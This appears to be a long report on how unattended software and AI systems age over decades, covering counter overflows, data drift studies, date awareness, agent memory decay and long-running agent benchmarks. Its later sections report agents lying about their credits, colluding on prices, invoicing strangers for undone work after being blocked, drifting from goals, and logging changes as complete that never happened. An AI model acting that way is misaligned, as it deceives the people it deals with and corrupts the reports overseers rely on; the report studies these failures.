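The US aviation regulator, FAA (2015), warned that a Boeing 787 powered continuously for 248 days could lose all its alternating-current power, because a counter in its generator control units would overflow. The period matches a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second, which runs out after 248.55 days. IndustryWeek's *FAA Warns Boeing 787 Bug Could Shut Off Aircraft Power* reported that all four of the aircraft's units would shut down together, so the duplication gave no protection. The FAA first required airlines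 to switch the power off periodically. Its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) later required them to install new software.

In 2019 the computer maker HPE warned customers that some of its solid-state drives would fail permanently after 32,768 hours of operation, or about three years and nine months. That is one more than the largest number a signed 16-bit counter can hold. Owners who didn't update the firmware in time would lose the data on the drives. Drives that had entered service together would fail at almost the same time, including any that held backups.

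Other limits fall on fixed dates. The original GPS signal gives the week as a ten-bit number, which returns to zero every 1,024 weeks, or 19.6 years. An unprepared receiver may then report a date almost twenty years in the past. The number last returned to zero in April 2019, when New York City's municipal wireless network went down, and will do so again in November 2038. Many older programs store time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970 in a signed 32-bit number, which reaches its maximum on 19 January 2038. A station left unattended from the end of 2026 would reach both dates in its twelfth year.

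| Fault | What sets it off | Would regular restarts prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot clock | Hours since the last restart | Yes |
| Boeing 787 counter | 248 days since power was last off | Yes, with the power off |
| HPE drives | 32,768 operating hours in total | No |
| GPS week number | Date | No |
| 32-bit time | Date | No |

Running more copies doesn't help find such faults, since none would reach day 248 in a six-month test. Builders can instead set the clock to a future date or start a counter just below its limit, and see the result within minutes. They first have to know the counter exists, which is difficult if it is inside another company's component.

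The station's pattern of use also matters. A camera station that starts up for one hour a day would never reach 248 days of continuous running, and its drive would accumulate only 7,300 hours in 20 years, but its clock would still reach 2038.

### Leaks and restarts

A program can also deteriorate while it runs, even though its code stays the same. Engineers call this software ageing. The program may reserve memory and fail to release it, leave files open, or accumulate small rounding errors, as the Patriot did.

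Suppose the software on a camera station leaks one kilobyte of memory for every image it processes. At one image a minute, day and night, it loses about 0.26 gigabytes in a six-month test. If the station has 4 gigabytes to spare, nobody notices anything wrong during the test, but the memory runs out after about seven and a half years.

Restarting a program releases the memory it has taken up. Engineers sometimes do this before anything has failed, which they call rejuvenation. They used it in the system that collected billing data from most US telephone exchanges, and operators of a large telephone switch restored its full capacity by occasionally rebooting it. Aircraft get the same benefit from their normal schedule, since few flight control systems run for more than 20 hours before a restart is possible, according to Electronic Design's *The Limits of Testing in Safe Systems*.

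Restarting an unattended computer is risky because nobody is there to help if it doesn't come back on. If one restart in 100,000 fails permanently, restarting every night for 20 years has a 7% chance of disabling the station for good. Restarting once a month reduces that chance to about 0.24%, and the memory leak stays below about 45 megabytes. The builders can therefore choose the interval based on how fast the program leaks memory, if they measured memory use during the test as well as checking that the program still worked.

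A restart also returns the software to the known state that statistical testing requires, but it clears only working memory. A full disk, a damaged database or a bad note in an agent's stored memory will remain.

### When the surroundings change

Many programs stop working because something outside them has changed. Digital certificates, which computers use to check each other's identity, have expiry dates. In March 2025, Google's second-generation Chromecast devices stopped working around the world because a ten-year certificate had expired. Google fixed them with an update, but an unattended device could not rely on getting one.

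The industry has agreed to reduce the maximum life of ordinary website certificates in stages to 47 days by 2029. If a station reported to its own website, the site's certificate would therefore change more than 100 times in 20 years. The station could accept each new certificate automatically, but only while it still trusted the organisation that issued them and supported the current security protocols. Communication networks have limited lives too. When AT&T closed its 3G network in 2022, older alarms and vehicle systems that could not use newer networks lost their connection.

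Attempts to run old research code show how much programs depend on the computers and software around them. In 2022 Ana Trisovic and colleagues reported on more than 9,000 files of code in the statistical language R, which researchers had deposited in a public archive between 2010 and 2020. About 74% stopped with an error when the team first ran them, and 56% still did after an automatic clean-up. Some had never been complete, and others referred to folders on the researchers' own computers or to software libraries that had since changed. The team moved the code to new computers, so these figures aren't failure rates for unattended systems. An unattended system that keeps its original computer, operating system and libraries avoids most of these problems, as long as it needs nothing from outside.

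An AI system that sends its inputs to a model on a company's servers depends on the company to keep that model available, and hosted models have had short service lives. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 in November 2022 and withdrew it in January 2024. It offered GPT-4.5 to developers for less than five months in 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and retired it in January 2026. None of these models stayed available for two years, while an unattended system might need to run for 20.

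A program that requests a retired model normally receives an error message, so the failure is at least easy to detect. If it uses a general model name that the company later assigns to a newer version, it keeps receiving answers, but from a model the builders never tested. Keeping a copy of the weights on the station removes both risks, but the builders then have to choose a model whose weights they can obtain and which is small enough to run on the station's hardware.

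## How fast does a frozen model go out of date?

A frozen model's weights don't change after its builders leave, so in year nineteen it still relies on what it learned before year one. How much worse its answers become depends on drift, which is a change in the inputs it receives or in the correct answers to them. When researchers ran frozen models on decades of later data, the changes in performance ranged from a loss of more than 20 percentage points to a small gain.

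### Three kinds of drift

The joint distribution of inputs and right answers gives the probability of each combination of the two. It can change in three ways:

- In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. Bushes grow around a pipeline, and the monitoring camera sees leaves where it used to see gravel. A lens that gets dirty with age can have a similar effect.
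- In label shift, some answers become more common, while the inputs that go with each answer stay the same. An old pipe leaks more often than a new one, though each leak looks just as it did before.
- In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes. The operator starts pumping thicker oil, friction increases, and a pressure drop of 0.6 bar, which used to indicate a small leak, becomes normal.

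Label shift can do harm even if a detector recognises leaks as well as ever. Suppose it misses 10% of leaks and raises a false alarm on 1% of other readings. If the share of readings taken during a leak rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the detector misses ten times as many leaks, but its overall error rate rises only from 1.01% to 1.09%.

Changes in the law are a clear case of concept drift, because the right answer changes on a known date. Before 1 January 2025, a German tenant who objected to an eviction on grounds of hardship had to do so in a signed letter. Since then, an email has been enough. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested two language models on 115 questions that depended on amendments made after their training data ended. Working from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24%. Neither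 gave fully correct legal reasoning for any question. ChatGPT-5.1 never declined to answer, and in most cases the models confidently applied the old rule.

When Prior and colleagues let both models look up the law in force on the date of each case, each reached the right outcome on at least 83% of the questions. A frozen model can therefore follow a changing rule if somebody keeps the legal source it consults up to date. An unattended system would need a source that updates itself and stays reachable for twenty years.

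### How much can drift raise the error rate?

The total variation distance, d, measures how far the joint distribution has moved. It is the largest change in the probability of any event, and it runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap between old and new). "The model gives a wrong answer" is one such event, so its probability can't change by more than d:

new error rate ≤ old error rate + d

In the label-shift example, the share of leaks rose from 0.001 to 0.01, so d is 0.009. The error rate rose by 0.0008, well within the limit.

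Nobody can lower this limit without more information, because the model might get all the new cases wrong. But a large d may be harmless. If a replacement camera printed a logo in the corner of every image, d would be 1, even if the model ignored the corner and answered as well as before.

The limit is of little use for very rare failures. The camera station, which classifies 438,000 images in 20 years, has a 99% chance of avoiding a disabling error only if fewer than about 2 images in 100 million cause one. The limit can guarantee a rate that low only if d stays below 2 in 100 million for all 20 years.

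Nobody can know d when the builders leave, because calculating it requires the future distribution. Past drift puts an upper limit on d only if we assume that future drift will be no faster. The total distance is at most the sum of the yearly distances, so if the distribution moved by no more than 0.01 each year, it would move by no more than 0.20 in twenty years. But ten years of slow drift don't guarantee that drift will be slow in the eleventh. Even afterward, a system that records only its inputs can't detect pure concept drift, because detecting it requires the right answers, which somebody has to supply.

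### A century of school portraits

Old data can at least show how much performance a frozen model would have lost in the past. Researchers train a model on everything up to year i, test it on year j, and repeat this for every pair of years. The resulting grid of scores is called a temporal drift matrix. Each row contains one frozen model's scores across all test years. The diagonal cell is its score on unseen examples from the last year of its training data, and the cells for later years show how that score changed.

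Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, filled in such matrices for 21 image models that had to tell male from female students in 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors taken between 1905 and 2013. The most accurate models were convolutional networks, which look for small patterns anywhere in an image. The two larger ones scored about 92% to 93% on the year their training ended and lost about 14 percentage points on later years, averaged over all pairs of years. The model that lost the least accuracy, a small network that treats the image as a plain list of pixels, lost 7 points.

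Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that make a network accurate, such as details of hair and clothing, are often the first to go out of date. They advise weighing robustness as well as initial accuracy when choosing a model. But the steadiest model averaged only 62% accuracy on data from later years, while the best convolutional network averaged 79%. An owner who cares about correct answers would choose the convolutional network, even though its accuracy fell more.

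At the longest gaps, all the models scored close to 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. This may overstate the effect of age, because only models whose training ended by 1913 can be tested on portraits taken a hundred years later, and the earliest models had very few portraits to learn from. Those trained on 1905 alone scored between 40% and 70% on other portraits from that year, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

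The year in which training stopped made a bigger difference than the type of model:

| Type of model | Frozen in 1944: accuracy on later years | Change from 1944 | Frozen in 1978: accuracy on later years | Change from 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 80% | −17 points | 87% | +5 points |
| Residual (deeper convolutional) | 82% | −16 points | 88% | +1 point |
| Plain pixel list | 70% | −12 points | 79% | +5 points |
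| Vision transformer | 71% | −20 points | 74% | +6 points |
| Pretrained on other images | 67% | −21 points | 71% | +4 points |

The models frozen in 1978 did better over the next 35 years than they had in 1978. That year seems to have been unusually hard, perhaps because male and female students wore their hair more alike. The largest convolutional network frozen in 1978 scored 86% on portraits from that year, while the version frozen in 1944 scored 97% on portraits from 1944. Builders who had measured ageing from 1944 onwards would have badly misjudged how a model frozen in 1978 would age.

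Text gave different results. For seven subject categories on arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, most models started at about 97% or 98% and lost about 3 points between 2000 and 2025. These points are on a different scale from the portrait scores, because they measure how often a model ranks a paper that belongs to a category above one that doesn't. The comparison also makes the older models look better than they should, because most of them read the papers through RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019. A classifier "frozen in 2008" therefore already had access to later vocabulary. On Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, the models that fitted the wording most closely again lost the most.

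### Can builders correct for drift in advance?

If a model's weights moved steadily each time developers retrained it, builders might extend the trend and install next year's weights today. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested this idea. They trained models on one period after another and saved the weights each time. To predict the next set, they added a multiple α of the latest change per period:

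future weights = latest weights + α × (latest weights − previous weights)

They also tried more cautious methods, such as averaging old and new weights or shrinking the latest weights towards zero. The tasks included news summaries, scientific topics, satellite images and the yearbook portraits. No method consistently beat using the latest model. Shrinking the weights helped a little on the news tasks but not on the others.

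For one task, Madaan and colleagues chose α using future data, which builders couldn't do in practice. The best value kept changing and was sometimes negative, meaning that the weights should have moved backwards. They argue that no method can guarantee good results without an assumption about how the world will change, since the future could differ from the past in any way. The best choice for an unattended system is therefore usually the newest model available when it is left to run.

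### Gradual and sudden decay

The most widely quoted figure on ageing models comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which reported degradation in 91% of cases. Each case paired one of 32 datasets with one of four standard types of model, making 128 cases in all. The datasets covered 15 airports, 11 company shares, four hospital clinics, and temperature and humidity in Basel.

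For each pair, Vela and colleagues simulated many deployments. In each one, they picked a random date, trained a model on the year before it, and tested it on data from a random time later. They divided the later squared error by the squared error at the start, so a ratio of 2 meant the error had doubled. They excluded datasets with abrupt jumps and models that performed poorly from the beginning.

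Some models got worse gradually, and a few hardly changed in several years. Others worked well for a long time and then failed quickly. On one weather dataset, a neural network stayed accurate for about a year before its errors rose sharply, while a simple linear model trained on the same data remained accurate. In other cases the typical error stayed low but the worst errors grew, which would not be visible in an average. Errors also rose and fell with the seasons, especially for a network trained on only three months of weather.

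The 91% can't be used to predict how soon a particular product will fail or how large its errors will be, and *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) rejects its use as an estimate for medical image tools. The 128 pairs also overlap heavily, since 15 airports in one country share weather and holidays. Because the tests covered at most half of each dataset's time span, the oldest weather models were only about five years old.

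A frozen model's expected error can't change if the joint distribution stays exactly the same, so Vela and colleagues go too far in calling this ageing a separate phenomenon from drift. They did so because the data looked stable and different models aged differently. Their experiments do show that drift too slight to notice in a chart can make one model far less accurate while barely affecting another. Squared error makes such effects look large, since it has no upper limit and a few very inaccurate predictions can multiply it.

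### Hospital models followed for years

Hospitals keep dated records of both predictions and outcomes, so they provide some of the best evidence on ageing. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, replayed six years of visits to a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. The model estimated each child's chance of admission when the child arrived. Adding up these chances gave a forecast of how many beds the hospital would need that day. The researchers retrained the model at different intervals and compared the results over five years:

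| Retraining | AUROC | Average daily error (beds) |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.6 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.7 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.1 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.9 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.7 |

The model that nobody retrained had an AUROC of 0.852 in 2019, which fell only to 0.799 in 2024. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who was admitted above one who went home. Over the same period, its daily bed error rose from 2.7 to 10.6, at a hospital that admitted about 38 children a day.

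The two measures can diverge because ranking depends only on the order of the predicted chances, not their size. If every child's real chance of admission rose by a tenth, the ranking would stay correct but the forecast would fall about four beds short each day. Similarly, a system that acts when a probability crosses a fixed threshold, as the leak detector does at 50%, may still rank dangerous readings above safe ones after its alarms have become unreliable.

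Most of the deterioration in Perth came after January 2022, when COVID-19 cases surged in Western Australia. Williams and colleagues trained a second model to tell visits from 2022–2024 apart from those in the first year of data, and it did so with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. These figures give a rough lower limit on d. At any threshold, the share of late visits that such a model flags can exceed the share of early visits it flags by at most d. It follows that an AUROC of A requires

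d ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − A))

which is 0.60 for an AUROC of 0.92 and 0.86 for 0.99. The total variation bound would therefore have allowed an extra 60 percentage points of error, far more than the fall in ranking quality would suggest.

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) reports the same contrast in another emergency admission model, which was trained on data from 2016 and 2017 and then run unchanged on visits from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC averaged 0.875 on the later visits, slightly above the 0.860 on its training data, but its daily bed error rose from 0.04 to an average of 7.4. The 0.04 figure is optimistic because it was measured on the training data.

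*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (2026), an analysis of intensive care in the Polish region of Silesia from 2010 to 2020, separates "level drift" from "structural drift". With level drift, the overall risk changes but the relative importance of each factor stays the same, and resetting the baseline repairs the model. With structural drift, the relative importance of the factors changes, so someone has to refit the model. The Silesian model showed only level drift. Many individual factors had changed, but their effects partly cancelled out. Resetting a baseline takes little work, but it still requires recent outcomes and a person or automatic procedure to use them.

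All these studies replayed old data, but *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, July 2026) reported on four systems that one large healthcare organisation had used on real patients without changing the models or thresholds. None kept the performance it had shown before deployment. The predicted probabilities became unreliable in all four, often before the ranking did. Changes in how staff worked, which left data missing or late, were more closely linked to the decline than changes in the patients. Missing and late inputs often gave an early warning, and a system can measure them without knowing the right answers.

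A remote station has no staff changing their routines around it. But if it receives weather reports or pumping schedules from another organisation, a change in their format or timing could harm it in the same way.

### A language model from 1930

Few datasets allow tests over gaps of fifty years or more. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) instead trained a 13-billion-parameter language model, talkie, only on English text from before 1931. They then gave talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and used its predictions to measure how surprising the text of each one was.

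Surprise here measures how improbable the text was under the model, in bits per byte. A byte is roughly one letter, so one bit per byte means the model gave each letter a probability of one half on average, and 1.5 bits means about 35%. Average surprise rose for events after 1930, climbed most in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Surprise doesn't measure how often a frozen model fails, so this pattern doesn't show that the model gets worse for a few decades and then stops. Surprise depends on names and vocabulary as well as on what happened, so a sentence about television could score high even if the model could correctly answer a question about it. A fluent falsehood in the style of 1925 might score very low. Surprise may also level off once most of the vocabulary is unfamiliar, even if the model's answers about the later world keep getting worse.

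Some later text also got into the training data. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. This probably makes events of the 1930s and 1940s seem less surprising than they should, and may explain part of the steep rise afterwards.

### What year is it?

A language model left running for years also needs to know that time has passed. Builders can put the current date in its instructions each day, as they do for many chatbots. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that this changes what a model states about the date without necessarily changing how it uses language.

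One study used two methods to measure what year a model takes to be the current one. The first was to ask the model directly, and the second was to give it the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and see whether it continued in the past tense or in the present or future. The first year for which it preferred the present or future was its implied current year. In 13 models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, the implied current year was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data.

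The researchers then took a small model that they had trained to use a date in its instructions and told it that it was some other year between 1900 and 2250. It stated that year correctly 94.6% of the time, but its implied year matched in only 1.7% of cases. When told that it was 2041, it gave the year as 2041 but began to prefer the present or future tense for years from 2024 onwards. In nine newer Gemma and Qwen models, the implied year matched for between 0.3% and 53% of the target years, and larger models weren't reliably better.

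Retraining on texts with shifted dates moved the year implied by the model's verb tenses only when the target year was fairly close. Editing the weights directly worked better, but left the year the model stated almost unchanged. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested verb tense, so nobody knows how often this inconsistency would cause a practical mistake. In 2041, an agent that reads "inspection due in 2035" might still treat it as a future event. Ordinary code that compares the due date with the current date would avoid this.

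### Which tasks age slowly?

A frozen model goes out of date slowly on tasks where the answer follows from the input by rules that don't change. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) generated 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months and gave them to eight models whose training data ended at different points in that period. The models were about two percentage points more accurate on questions from papers published after their training data ended. When asked instead to fill in words removed from the papers' summaries, most models did slightly worse on the later papers.

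Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to memory. A model may have seen the exact wording of an older summary, which helps it restore a missing word but not solve a new problem. Some apparent ageing therefore occurs because the model lacks this unfair advantage on newer material. Builders who test a model on material it has already seen will overestimate its accuracy from the first day, even if the world stays the same.

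Talkie, a model trained only on text from about 1930 or earlier, gives similar evidence over a much longer gap. Levine and colleagues compared it with an otherwise identical model trained on modern web pages. The two performed similarly on basic language understanding and work with numbers, but talkie did worse on knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference. When given a few examples, models trained only on old text could write very simple programs in Python, which was created some sixty years after their training data ended.

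Models for tasks based on the human body can also go out of date slowly. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026), a Hong Kong model trained only on patients from 2008 predicted deaths among 2018 patients with an AUROC of 0.852. A model trained on 2017 patients scored 0.878, and the best result, 0.881, came from 2013 data. The ten-year-old model ranked patients by risk only slightly worse than the newer ones, though the Perth figures are a reason to check the predicted probabilities separately.

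A frozen model goes out of date faster on tasks where people can change the right answer, as with laws, prices, fashions and hospital routines. A pipeline detector should therefore last longer if it relies on pressure and flow than if it relies on what a healthy pipe usually looks like. If a reliable source exists, changeable facts are better kept outside the model, in a table that a program can update. Even the pressure detector depends on human choices, because its 0.5-bar threshold suits one type of oil and one set of pumps, and the operator could change either in an afternoon.

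## How does an agent that keeps a memory change while it runs?

An AI agent is a language model that works through tasks in steps and can use tools. It usually takes notes as it works and reads them again later. These notes can change its behaviour while its weights stay the same, whereas a classifier with frozen weights processes its millionth image exactly as it processed its first. The agent's behaviour can change because each answer depends on the text in front of the model as well as the weights, and that text includes the agent's own notes.

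Suppose an agent runs the pipeline station. After a storm in its second month, it writes the note "sensor 3 reads low after rain, ignore". Nine years later the pipe leaks near sensor 3 on a wet day. The agent finds the note and reports no leak, although a fresh copy of the same model with an empty memory might have raised the alarm.

An agent with a memory saves summaries, notes or files and retrieves some of them when a new task arrives. It uses what it retrieves to decide what to do, then records that decision in its next note, so one wrong conclusion can influence many later ones.

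Identical copies of an agent also become different over time. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the same agent may take different steps each time it repeats a task, and an agent with a memory keeps a record of those differences. After a year, a hundred copies are all slightly different. A copy that the owner keeps at home is then a poor guide to how the station in the field will behave, unless the owner can give it the station's memory.

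### Four ways to lose a fact

The most detailed measurements are in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026). Zhu, Ro and colleagues ran a benchmark called AgingBench on ten memory systems and six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their 400 runs lasted 50 to 200 sessions each. A session was a conversation of roughly 1,800 words between an assistant and a user, in one of six settings such as research, a personal schedule or a software project. They planted facts in the conversations and asked about them at intervals.

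They distinguish four mechanisms:

- In compression, the agent drops details when it shortens or rewrites its memory, before it knows which ones it will need.
- In interference, the right fact is still in the memory, but similar entries crowd it out. The agent retrieves the threshold for valve 7 instead of valve 3.
- In revision, a value has changed and the agent still uses an old one.
- In maintenance, somebody does something to the system, such as replacing the model that manages the memory, and knowledge disappears as a result.

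In the main experiments, the planted facts all appeared in the first eight of 50 sessions. The table shows what had happened to them by the last session when GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, both managed the memory and answered the questions:

| Memory system | How it works | Facts no longer stored | Accuracy lost on facts still stored | Changed values answered with another version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
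| Naive RAG | Keeps every message and searches them | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| MemoryOS | Sorts messages into pages, topics and a user profile | 0% | 22 points | 85% |
| SimpleMem | Extracts short statements and plans its searches | 0% | 11 points | 9% |
| Notebook | The model adds, edits and deletes notes | 9% | 3 points | 6% |
| Summarize | Rewrites one summary after each session | 56% | 21 points | 13% |
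| Consolidating | Keeps the latest session and summarises the rest | 97% | 17 points | 4% |

Systems that keep everything lose no facts but often return the wrong entry, while those that keep rewriting a short summary follow the latest values fairly well but lose the rest. Some combinations of model and memory system hardly deteriorated. For example, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, the notebook lost 1% of its facts, lost 3 points of accuracy on the rest, and gave an outdated value for 4% of the attributes that had changed.

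A better model improves only the stages of the memory system that the model itself carries out. With the notebook, fact accuracy at session 50 rose from 19% with the old GPT-4o mini to 87% with GPT-6 Luna. With naive RAG, the same change of model raised accuracy only from 58% to 62%, because a search index chooses which messages the model sees.

Replacing the model can also do harm. Zhu and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 manage a consolidating memory, then switched to the newer Haiku 5.5 at session 30. By session 50, the share of stored facts lost was 64 percentage points higher than in a run without the switch.

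### Finding the stage that failed

Two agents can give the same wrong answer for different reasons. To separate them, Zhu and colleagues asked the same questions under three conditions and compared the accuracies:

- A₁: the agent works as built.
- A₂: a perfect search supplies the relevant entries from the agent's own memory.
- A₃: the model receives the relevant passages from the original conversations.

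The retrieval error is A₂ − A₁, the writing error is A₃ − A₂, and the error in using the information is 1 − A₃. If an agent scored 60%, 75% and 98%, retrieval would account for 15 points of error, writing for 23 and use for 2. The perfect search also returns the similar wrong entries, without marking which entries are correct.

In one test, a user's budget app worked with ZephyrBank and a friend's app worked with StarlingBank. When asked 40 sessions later which bank the user's app worked with, six of seven memory systems wrongly answered StarlingBank. Three of them answered correctly when given a perfect search. Better search would not have helped the other three, which needed the original conversation because they had not stored the link between the app and its bank.

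GPT-6 Luna had an error rate of at most 3% when it received only the relevant passages. When the researchers mixed those passages into the agent's normal context, the error rate at session 50 was 2% with naive RAG but 20% with Mem0, a system that extracts facts from conversations.

Wrong answers usually looked normal. With naive RAG, the model rarely reported that it had no answer and increasingly gave another person's value. Accuracy fell further when the researchers requested a task that depended on a remembered fact, such as writing an email to "my current nutritionist", instead of asking for the fact directly. Only a minority of the failed replies requested the missing information from the user, and an unattended station has no user to provide it.

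### How a memory loses most of itself in one night

An agent's memory can decline abruptly. Zhu and colleagues followed one fact, the user's favourite cosmetics brand, through a notebook that GPT-4o mini managed. The model first recorded the brand as a shop. By session 12 it was naming a neighbour's brand instead, although the original note was still there. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five. The notebook then refilled with later material, and the agent confidently gave the brand a college roommate liked.

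A summary also lost the same fact, but less noticeably. As the summary grew, the line about the brand moved from 40% of the way through to 93%. The summary then exceeded its word limit, and the software cut off the end, including that line.

Small losses matter when an agent rewrites its memory thousands of times. Suppose it rewrites its memory every night, with a one-in-a-thousand chance each time of dropping a particular fact, such as which valve must never close. In a six-month test, the agent has a 17% chance of losing the fact. Over 20 years, or 7,300 rewrites, that chance rises to about 99.93%. To have a 99% chance of keeping the fact that long, the agent could lose it in only about one in 730,000 rewrites. Builders can avoid the problem by putting such facts in a file that the agent can read but not change.

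### Which mechanisms need no human?

Three of the four mechanisms continue when nobody touches the system. Compression and interference need only a growing history, and revision needs only a changing world. Maintenance, as AgingBench tests it, requires somebody to replace a model, so it shouldn't affect a station that stores its own model weights, but it could affect one that calls a company's hosted model. An automatic clean-up of a full disk could do similar damage, though the experiments didn't cover this.

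At one session a day, the longest AgingBench runs would last 200 days, less than 3% of 20 years. The 50-session runs contained as much competing material as 200 ordinary sessions, so they were harder than their length suggests. But runs this short can't show what happens after thousands of sessions, when a memory system may reach a limit that short tests don't approach. AgingBench limited summaries to 4,000 words, which would have to represent about 13 million words after 20 years of daily sessions.

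The notebook has the opposite problem, because the model reads all of it each time. After the mass deletion, the notebook in the cosmetics example grew by about five notes a session. At that rate it would hold about 35,000 notes after 20 years, and the agent would probably have to search it or shorten it, as the less reliable systems do. The conversations were also synthetic, and Zhu and colleagues say the results still need to be checked against records from deployed agents.

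### Agents that run businesses

AgingBench tests whether an agent remembers, but an agent can remember the facts and still stop doing its job. The longest common test of whether an agent keeps doing its job is Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. Suppliers may cheat, deliver late or go out of business. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026), a talk by an Andon Labs co-founder, compares the benchmark's roughly 2,000 turns with 175 or fewer in the others it lists.

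In the original version, every model had runs that went wrong. The Decoder reported that in a typical failure, an agent believed an order had arrived when it hadn't, then got stuck in a loop or gave up. Letting a model read more text at once (a longer context window) didn't prevent these failures.

Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra finished the simulated year with an average of $15,515 over five runs, and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The best models used their tools at a steady rate all year and showed no sign of getting worse. This is the best evidence that an agent with notes and reminders can stay coherent through thousands of steps. But five one-year runs are only five simulated unit-years. Even if none of them broke down, the zero-failure bound would be 0.6 failures a year, and an agent with that rate would have about a six-in-a-million chance of lasting 20 years.

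Agents have found real businesses harder to run, and the tests have been much shorter. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five companies with $1,000 apiece and no human help. All 15 lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 12 sales in total, none by GPT-6.2 Astra, which lost the least. Few human businesses make a profit in their first 77 hours either, so these results show little about how the agents would change over time.

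Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a 72-hour trial in which seven agents each received $300 and a computer. None earned any revenue. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, it began sending invoices to strangers for work it hadn't done. Almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight. A watchdog timer might miss a sleep like this, because the agent has scheduled its next step for later.

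PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) is a more positive report about an agent that ran a café in Stockholm. It describes the café after two weeks.

### Fifteen days in a simulated town

Agents working together can also influence one another. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put groups of ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The agents had diaries and records of events and relationships. They had to keep up their energy to survive and could pass laws by vote. Every group had the same rules, which banned theft, violence and arson.

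| Model behind the agents | Alive after 15 days | Rule-breaking | New articles in the town's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | None | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Rose steadily throughout | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | Rose fast until all had died, within four days | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | Very little | 0 |
| All four, mixed | 3 of 10 | Rose fast, then levelled off | 15 |

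The groups had clearly diverged within the first week, so a test of a few days can identify some bad designs that a one-hour test would miss. The figures come from one representative run of each group, but Akkil and colleagues saw the same general pattern in repeat runs. The researchers used the companies' cheaper models, which are now several generations old.

Counting only banned actions made the Claude group look better than it was. The researchers also found 18 cases in which a Claude agent asked others for credits and claimed to have none, although the town's ledger showed that it had some.

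An agent's behaviour also depended on which other agents it ran with. Grok agents broke rules in 4.6% of their actions when they ran only with each other and in 0.4% in the mixed group. This matters over twenty years because other people will replace the agents that an unattended agent deals with. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. If an agent had stored that agreement as a fact, its memory would have been wrong within days.

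### Does the goal stay the same?

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal in its original instructions. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured it over more than 100,000 tokens of text, in environments with competing goals. All the agents drifted more when the task required them to adapt over a long period under pressure. One cause seems to be that models become more likely to continue the patterns in their recent text as that text gets longer.

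Recent models resist goal drift better than earlier ones. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents told to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits mostly kept to this goal under pressure. But when researchers gave them the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too. An agent that reads its own old notes may drift in a similar way if an early mistake makes the wrong goal look like established practice. This remains a guess, because the experiment used other agents' histories.

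*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) plots survival curves for agents that had to keep waiting for a larger reward. Agents gave in before the wait ended in about 17% of 84,540 runs. Those that gave in near the end were more likely to blame tiredness, although language models don't get tired over 20 steps. The study used mostly small, older models, and some of the instructions told the agent to act like a child who craved the reward.

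These experiments are far shorter than years of service. One simulated year in Vending-Bench 2 produces 60 to 100 million tokens, at least 600 times the length of the 2025 goal-drift test. The more alarming figures in *Agent Drift* (2026), including a 42% fall in task success, are projections from a simulation rather than measurements of agents in use.

### Agents that change their own rules and tools

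Self-modification ranges from editing a to-do list to rewriting the program that runs the agent. The milder forms are common, but there is little data on the stronger ones. In Emergence World, the agents added 59 articles to their constitutions. They could also write new tools in code, which became available once the group approved them. They produced two tools, and used one six times and the other three times.

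Voting was a weak check on these changes. The Claude group cast 98% of its votes in favour of the proposals. The mixed group approved a proposal to create a new member, and its records listed the change as complete. The surviving members wrote a welcome letter and spent days preparing, but no new member appeared. An unattended agent could record a repair that never happened in the same way.

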